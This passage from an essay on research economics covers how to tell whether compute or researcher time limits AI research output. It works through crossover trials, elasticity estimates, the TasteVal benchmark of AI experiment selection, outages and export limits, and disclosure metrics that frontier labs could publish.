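METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect. METR also plans to use surveys, records of everyday work and tests of agents working alone.

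A compute trial can have the same problem. A team that knows its quota will double in March may save its largest experiments until then, which would make the extra chips look more valuable than they are. Teams therefore have to commit to their plans before the lottery.

### Counting settled questions

It is better to count the questions a team settles than the runs it launches, because a team with twice the chips will launch more runs whether or not it learns more. Before the lottery, each team lists the questions it wants to answer, ranks them by importance, and states what evidence would settle each one. Afterwards, two people outside the team who don't know its quota decide which questions the evidence settled. Showing that an idea doesn't work counts as much as showing that it does.

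A fixed list can miss part of the benefit, since extra compute may matter most for questions a team would never have planned to ask. The group can reduce this problem by having each team write two lists, one for each quota, before it knows which quota comes first. If the lists are identical, the team probably has no good use for the extra chips, and the group learns this before renting any.

### What eight teams can show

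Suppose the invented group runs the crossover, and teams settle 1.2 times as many questions on average with the doubled quota. The head had predicted 1.5 times. The analyst works out the uncertainty as follows:

1. For each team, she takes the natural logarithm of its output with the doubled quota divided by its output with the normal one. The average is 0.182, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2. Dividing by the logarithm of 2 gives an elasticity of 0.26, less than half of the predicted 0.58.
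2. The eight logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.30. About two thirds of such teams would fall between 0.89 and 1.62 times their normal output.
3. The standard error of the average is 0.30/√8, or 0.106.
4. With eight teams, a 95 percent interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side, from −0.069 to 0.433. That is an output of 0.93 to 1.54 times the normal one, or an elasticity of −0.10 to 0.62.

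The interval includes both 1.0, which would mean the extra chips did nothing, and the head's figure of 1.5. Sholto Douglas's guess about the Gemini program implies an elasticity of 0.70, which would have given 1.62 times the output. The interval excludes that figure, but he was describing a much larger organization. The trial cost $1.3 million and did not settle the main disagreement.

If the true effect is 1.2 and the spread stays the same, the group would need about two dozen teams for an 80 percent chance of an interval that excludes 1.0, and it has only eight. It could instead put those eight through the crossover three times. If the spread comes entirely from ordinary ups and downs, such as a lucky result or a researcher on leave, the standard deviation would fall to 0.17 and the interval would narrow to between 1.04 and 1.39, which excludes both 1.0 and 1.5. But the trial would take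 at least 36 weeks, and repetition wouldn't help much if the teams differ in how much they gain from chips.

### Spillovers and short trials

Even a narrow interval can be wrong about the whole group, because what one team gets affects the others. Suppose the group doubles four teams' quotas without renting more chips, and those teams' jobs push everyone else's back in the queue. If the four teams settle 10 percent more questions than usual and the others 10 percent fewer, the comparison gives 1.1/0.9, or 1.22. That looks like the result above, although the group has gained nothing.

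Limited review capacity can cause a similar error. If two reviewers can handle the extra results from four teams but not from all eight, the trial would overstate the gain from doubling the whole cluster. A trial can also understate the gain if teams with the normal quota learn from the results of teams with the larger one. To check for these errors, the analyst can record how long results wait for review and count the questions settled by the whole group.

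Six weeks may also be too short to show the lasting effect of extra compute. A team may have a backlog of runs ready to start on the first day, so its early gains may not last. But it won't start a four-month project with chips it will lose in six weeks, and large projects may be where extra compute helps most. The analyst can check whether the gain changes between the first and last weeks, though a trend will be hard to see with eight teams. The teams will also know that the result may decide their quotas, so the head should promise in advance that no team's own result will count against it.

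### Varying labor and compute together

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill propose a trial of this kind for AI research generally, randomly allocating compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much software innovation each achieves. They doubt that experiments will settle everything, partly because testing whether an idea works at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

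Cunningham and colleagues would randomize labor as well as compute. Each team would work in four conditions: normal resources, twice the labor, twice the compute, and twice both. The results would provide the three multipliers that the head had to guess, which would give an estimate of the elasticity of substitution. But few groups could hire 20 skilled researchers for six weeks and then let them go, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labor as a cheaper substitute. A group can double a team's budget for agents and cut it again six weeks later. In the invented group, the $46,000 that one researcher costs over six weeks would pay for 18 accelerators running agents.

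Using agents as a stand-in for researchers measures how well agents and experimental compute replace each other, which may be quite different from how well people and compute do. Agents also need researchers to direct them, so doubling the number of agents may only give the same five people more questions to answer. The group has to give agents their own accelerators, or they will take chips from the experiments whose effect the group is trying to measure.

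Eight teams would be too few to measure substitution anyway. The head's answers implied that the inputs were complements if doubling both gave 2.0 times the output, and substitutes if it gave 1.8. If the spread in the invented trial comes entirely from ordinary variation, telling these results apart would take roughly 130 teams, so only a large laboratory could try.

Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomized trial to measure how much research productivity rises with more capable AI. A laboratory could run one by giving a new model to half of its teams a month before the others.

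### Pricing better experiments in compute

Choosing experiments well can also save compute, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure how much in *TasteVal*. They built eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a small language model, and had a model or a human expert decide which experiments to run. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the result. Each attempt had one H100 GPU, 40 hours of GPU time as measured by nvidia-smi, and 120 hours in all.

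At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert ends at some score after 40 hours and the model first reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. When the model ends below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. The table shows some of the 20 models Jaffe and Sherburn tested.

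| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The best models' compute multipliers have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. Opus 5.5 matched the expert with less than half the compute, but its final score was only 14 percent better. If choosing better experiments is equivalent to having more compute, 2.3 times the compute raised the final score by only 14 percent on these tasks, an elasticity of about 0.16. The estimate is rough because the scores have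 no natural unit, but it suggests that returns to compute fall quickly once a question is nearly settled. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, only 43 percent of runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 21 percent of runs by GPT-5 improved their chosen solution.

If the invented group chose all its experiments 1.5 times as well, it would get as much from its 512 accelerators as it would now get from 768. This estimate is probably optimistic. TasteVal measures serial compute, where each experiment can build on the last. Forty hours on one chip leave time to learn from more than 20 experiments in a row, but one hour on 40 chips does not. TasteVal's tasks also have fast, reliable scoring, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. TasteVal's tasks also don't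 test whether a researcher can choose a problem worth solving.

TasteVal also gives a rough exchange rate between inference compute and experimental compute. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. The extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53 percent, or roughly $140. On a single GPU, it saves at most $28 of the $100 spent on GPU time, so it isn't worth the money. If the same gain held for experiments on 100 GPUs, it would save about $2,800. A group with large experiments should therefore be more willing to spend on inference than one with small experiments.

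### Outages and quota cuts

Sometimes a resource changes by accident. When a cooling failure shuts down half the cluster, or a cloud contract lapses, the analyst can compare teams that lost chips with teams that didn't. Comparisons based on deliberate cuts tend to overstate the value of compute, because managers usually cut the quotas of teams whose projects are going badly, and those teams' output would probably have fallen anyway.

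Short interruptions can also exaggerate the effect of a resource. Suppose four teams in the invented group lose half their chips for two weeks and settle 30 percent fewer questions than the other teams, which implies an elasticity of 0.51. But the researchers spend those two weeks writing code and analyzing old results, and over the next four weeks they settle 10 percent more questions than usual. Over all six weeks, they had five sixths of their normal compute and produced 97 percent of their normal output, which implies an elasticity of 0.19. The analyst should therefore keep counting settled questions for several weeks after the chips return.

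Like the earlier questions about loss, even a careful estimate from an outage is a poor guide to what more compute would add. Unexpected gains, such as another division lending its spare chips for a month, are more useful for deciding on a purchase. They are less common, and an analyst needs to have the list of questions ready in advance.

### Labs under chip export limits

The largest natural experiment of this kind is the US restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories didn't choose the restriction, so the change in their access to chips doesn't simply reflect how promising their research was. Their continued progress doesn't by itself show that compute matters less than people think.

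That conclusion doesn't follow, because many of the ideas a laboratory uses come from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models depend on ideas from computer vision, and that OpenAI often draws on academic research. A laboratory with few chips can build on methods that laboratories with many chips discovered and published, so its progress partly reflects other people's compute. Nobody outside knows how much it would have achieved without the limits.

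TasteVal offers little help here. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the same compute multiplier as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, is not far behind. But the multiplier measures how well a finished model chooses experiments, not how many chips or researchers it took to build the model.

Export limits also make spending data harder to interpret. Whitfill and Wu's data include DeepSeek. If the limits kept DeepSeek from buying all the chips it wanted, its ratio of compute to staff is distorted, as it would be in any shortage.

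Outsiders can still learn how such laboratories adapt. If a laboratory spends unusual effort on reducing the compute that training needs, or avoids topics that need large experiments, the workaround test from growth economics suggests that compute binds there. Measuring how tightly it binds would require internal records. A laboratory that suddenly lost access to a type of chip could compare teams that had depended on it with teams that hadn't, if it had already been counting the questions each team settled.

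## Reaching a verdict when the measures disagree

The invented group now has conflicting evidence from a questionnaire, a manager, project timelines, cluster records, a budget and a trial. These sources measure different things, so reading them together is more useful than averaging them. For example, whether a long queue indicates a compute shortage depends on whether the chips are busy with good runs or sitting idle.

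In the table, useful utilization is the share of all accelerator-hours that go to active work that produces a usable result. It was 43 percent in the invented group.

| Pattern | What probably binds | What would overturn this |
|---|---|---|
| Long queues, low useful utilization | Scheduling: quotas, idle reservations, scattered chips | The queue stays just as long after the group has recovered the idle hours |
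| Long queues, high useful utilization, and teams settle more questions in a trial with extra chips | Accelerators | Every team gets extra chips, and the group as a whole settles no more questions |
| Short queues, many finished runs that nobody has analyzed | Researchers' time | Teams submit many large runs as soon as someone lifts their quota |
| Finished work waits for a reviewer or a decision | Review and decisions | Researchers move on without waiting, and the verdict rarely changes what they do |
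| Researchers switch projects while access requests wait | Data | Projects that get their data stall at the next step anyway |

The analyst should fill in the last column with numbers before collecting any data, because a manager who already wants more chips can explain away almost any result afterwards.

Scheduling is an odd entry because it isn't a resource. Accelerators may well bind in that pattern, but the cheapest way for the group to get more accelerator time is to schedule its existing cluster better. The Princeton cluster, with its two-day waits and 29 percent SM activity, fits this pattern.

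A shortage of researchers' time is easy to confuse with a shortage of review when the same senior people analyze their own runs and review everyone else's. A week of their diaries shows which of the two jobs they put off.

### Several constraints in one organization

The trial gave the invented group an average elasticity of 0.26 for compute. Suppose two of its eight teams train large models and have an elasticity of 0.9, while the other six study small models and have 0.05. The average is still 0.26. If all teams produce the same amount, $1 million of accelerators raises the group's output by 2.3 percent when shared equally and by about 8 percent when they all go to the two large-model teams.

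The group might not need to buy anything. If each of the six small-model teams gave 20 of its 64 accelerators to the other two teams, the six would lose about 2 percent of their output and the other two would gain about 80 percent. The group's total output would rise by 19 percent.

The trial can't rule this out. Such a split would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.27 between the teams' results, and the analyst found 0.30. Luck could also have produced that spread, and she would have to repeat the trial with the same teams to tell the two explanations apart. In the meantime, she can sort the teams by type of work, as long as she does so without looking at their results.

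A researcher's bottleneck can also differ from her organization's. Suppose she loses two days a week to the compute queue, and the head of the group gives her jobs priority. She finishes more runs, but her results then wait for two reviewers who already work at full capacity. She was right that the queue slowed her own work, yet the group's output stays the same. The reviewers might not report any obstacle, since they always have something to review.

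### A verdict for the invented group

Twenty-four of the 40 researchers named waiting for accelerators as their main obstacle, but this turned out to be almost no evidence either way. The head's predictions imply elasticities of 0.58 for compute and 0.32 for staff. The cluster audit found that better use of the chips could increase capacity by half. The trial measured an elasticity of 0.26, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.62.

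On the head's figures, an extra $1 million a year adds 5.2 percent to output if the group spends it on accelerators and 2.0 percent if it hires. The money buys 8.9 percent more accelerators, so with the trial's elasticity of 0.26, the gain from accelerators falls to 2.3 percent. The estimate for hiring stays at 2.0 percent because nobody has tested the head's figure for staff.

These two numbers are nearly equal, but only one of them comes from a measurement. The trial cut the head's estimate for compute by more than half. If she overestimated the value of staff in the same proportion, the elasticity of staff is 0.14, $1 million of hiring adds only 0.9 percent, and chips are clearly better. If the true elasticity of compute is near the bottom of the trial's interval, hiring is clearly better. The group doesn't know enough to choose between chips and hiring.

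The organization does know enough to recover its idle capacity first. Two engineers working on utilization for a year cost $0.8 million, which would rent about 37 more accelerators, a 7 percent increase. The engineers would therefore add more compute for the same money if they raised useful utilization from 43 percent to more than 46 percent, and the audit suggested that 65 percent might be possible. This comparison doesn't depend on the elasticity.

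The comparison with hiring depends on the elasticity of compute, though not very much. Two more researchers would raise output by 1.6 percent on the head's figure. At the trial's elasticity, the full improvement in utilization would raise it by 11 percent, and a third of the improvement would raise it by 4 percent. Hiring would raise output more only if the elasticity were below about 0.04, or 0.1 if the engineers achieve just a third of the improvement. The trial's interval includes such values, so choosing utilization could still be a mistake. But the loss would be fairly small, and the gain can outlast the engineers' year of work, whereas the group would have to pay rent on new chips every year.

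The engineers can also use the work as a second trial by improving two teams' jobs at a time, in an order set by lottery, so that the analyst can compare those teams with the ones still waiting. The full improvement should yield about 27 percent more settled questions if the head's elasticity is right, and 11 percent more if the first trial's is. Eight teams are too few to distinguish clearly between those predictions, but the group pays no extra rent for the evidence.

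Once the engineers have finished, the group should measure again before it spends anything on chips or staff, because the recovered capacity may have changed which of the two would add more. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, meaning that people and accelerators replace each other poorly. A 50 percent increase in effective compute then lowers the elasticity for compute from 0.26 to 0.20 and raises the elasticity for staff from 0.32 to 0.38. A further $1 million would add 1.8 percent if spent on chips and 2.4 percent if spent on hiring, which reverses the earlier order. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.89, as the head's answers implied, chips still add more.

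If the two options still look about equal after that, the group can stop measuring and pick the one that is easier to undo. Choosing an option worth 2.0 percent over one worth 2.3 percent loses 0.3 percent of output, or about $80,000 of the group's $27.2 million budget, while another twelve-week trial would cost $1.3 million.

### Relieving one constraint exposes the next

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once staff and their agents were producing more code, and that the company has far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer on proposed changes. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it relieves only part of the shortage of review.

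OpenAI describes a similar shift. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI adds that compute may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

Once a group has acted on a verdict, it should therefore treat that verdict as out of date and measure again before spending more on the same resource. It should start with the next step in the chain, where extra output will pile up first. In between, it can repeat the easy measures often and save the laborious ones for large decisions. The intervals below are a matter of judgment, since nobody seems to have tested them.

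| Measure | How often | Sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of waiting work | Weekly | |
| Queue time by cause, and SM activity | Monthly | The group changes its quotas or cluster |
| Questionnaire and interviews | Twice a year | The queue becomes much longer or shorter |
| Project timelines | Twice a year | Researchers adopt new coding agents |
| Counterfactual questions | Yearly, before the budget | A large purchase arrives, which tests the last forecast |
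| Cost shares at current prices | Yearly | The price of accelerators or salaries moves by a tenth |
| Trial | Before a large purchase | |

The analyst should also track how many accelerator-hours a typical experiment takes, because growth in that number alone can switch the binding resource from people to compute.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The software company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. They roughly did, but people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, so a pull request in 2026 was no longer the same unit of work as one in 2024.

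Measures of a binding constraint can become misleading when people are rewarded for improving them. If a manager praises short queues, researchers can shorten them by not submitting large jobs, and the cluster will seem to have improved. If she rewards teams for settling questions, they will list easy ones. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, but still thinks its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

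Keeping these figures out of performance reviews helps, but people will still learn which answers bring them more, because the group uses the measures to decide who gets what. It is safer to use the measures for decisions about the whole group than for dividing chips between teams. The analyst can also pair each figure with one that is harder to inflate, such as SM activity with a random check of whether runs gave usable results.

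### What outsiders can know about frontier laboratories

Outsiders have very little of this evidence for the companies that train the most capable models. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the extent to which compute bottlenecks frontier research "is not publicly established". The paper is about how governments could check compliance with a ban on some AI research, and checking would be easier if that research needed many chips.

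The evidence he cites is mixed. An earlier analysis by Barnett found that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop. But practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail at scale, so finding the good ones takes larger runs. Barnett's figure may also understate the need for compute if it leaves out failed ideas that researchers tested. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates also conflict, since one implies that people and compute are substitutes and the other that they are complements.

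The companies name several bottlenecks in their statements but don't rank them. Anthropic writes that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute, and that judging which problems matter is one area where people still have the advantage. In the same article, it attributes large-scale progress mostly to tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. OpenAI mentions "many potential bottlenecks" and calls compute "another gating factor".

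OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 240 working days a year, that comes to about $144,000 and $1.7 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but inference is now clearly a substantial input next to a researcher's salary.

The most useful public evidence comes from an unplanned experiment. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell 59.2 percent. Allocation to other model classes rose 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class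 work had used about a quarter of these GPUs, and that total allocation fell by only about 2 percent.

Researchers evidently had other runs ready, as one would expect if accelerators were scarce. If the chips had gone idle, that would have been good evidence that compute was not binding. But researchers can also fill free chips with runs of little value, and OpenAI reports what happened to GPU allocation but not to research results. The evidence also covers only one week.

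Staff surveys are the other main source. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. A fourfold gain for each person need not speed up the company's research much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the gain it observed.

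Redwood's author disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, rather than 40. These estimates imply average elasticities of about 0.19 for Anthropic's claim and 0.43 for Redwood's. A lower elasticity means that progress is held back more by something other than labor, such as compute or the length of training runs. The two elasticities differ by more than a factor of two, even though they describe the same company and one side can observe it from the inside.

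Anthropic has also relied on much smaller surveys. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. METR (2026) concluded that the survey results provide little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size and the granularity and framing of the questions, and noted that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

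In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model is "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and does not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. People evidently still matter to research there, but this doesn't show whether hiring another researcher would add more than spending the same salary on accelerators.

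### Records that companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research. Four of them overlap with the methods described here, and the ratings come from that paper.

| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Reported speed-up and hours saved for each type of task | High | Low |
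| Researcher time | Shares of time spent on coding, experiments, analysis, directing agents and checking their work | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Compute usage | Compute for training, evaluation, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |

The surveys would also ask staff whether AI tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher and how much they expect those tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months. Chan and colleagues warn that people may stop counting an automated task as part of their job, so its gains go unreported. New work, such as reading agents' logs, can go unreported too.

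For compute usage, Chan and colleagues suggest that one program label the jobs on a cluster while another labels the logs of internal agents and chats. Comparing internal agents with customers' use would help distinguish automation from ordinary growth. But companies may define the categories differently, and a more efficient algorithm can reduce the compute in a category even if the work stays the same. The surveys are the easiest of these records to publish but probably the weakest evidence. The compute records would reveal far more, including to competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report compute usage to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Such totals would hide differences between companies.

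All four metrics track automation, and none directly measures which resource binds. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could do most research tasks while a single human activity, such as setting research direction, still limits progress. Automating that activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. A company could learn more from the same survey by adding the three counterfactual questions about twice the staff, twice the compute and twice both. The answers would still be guesses, but outsiders could at least compare them across companies and over time.

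Voluntary publication has provided little so far. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) says outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed, even though their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They say the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody has enough data to tell.

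They propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold back progress. Companies could also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. These spending shares would be fairly easy to check against accounts, but they equal elasticities only if a company divides its budget well. A regulator that asked only for a company's opinion of how far each resource holds back progress would probably get more survey answers like the ones METR criticized, so the rules would have to specify which measurements a company must make.
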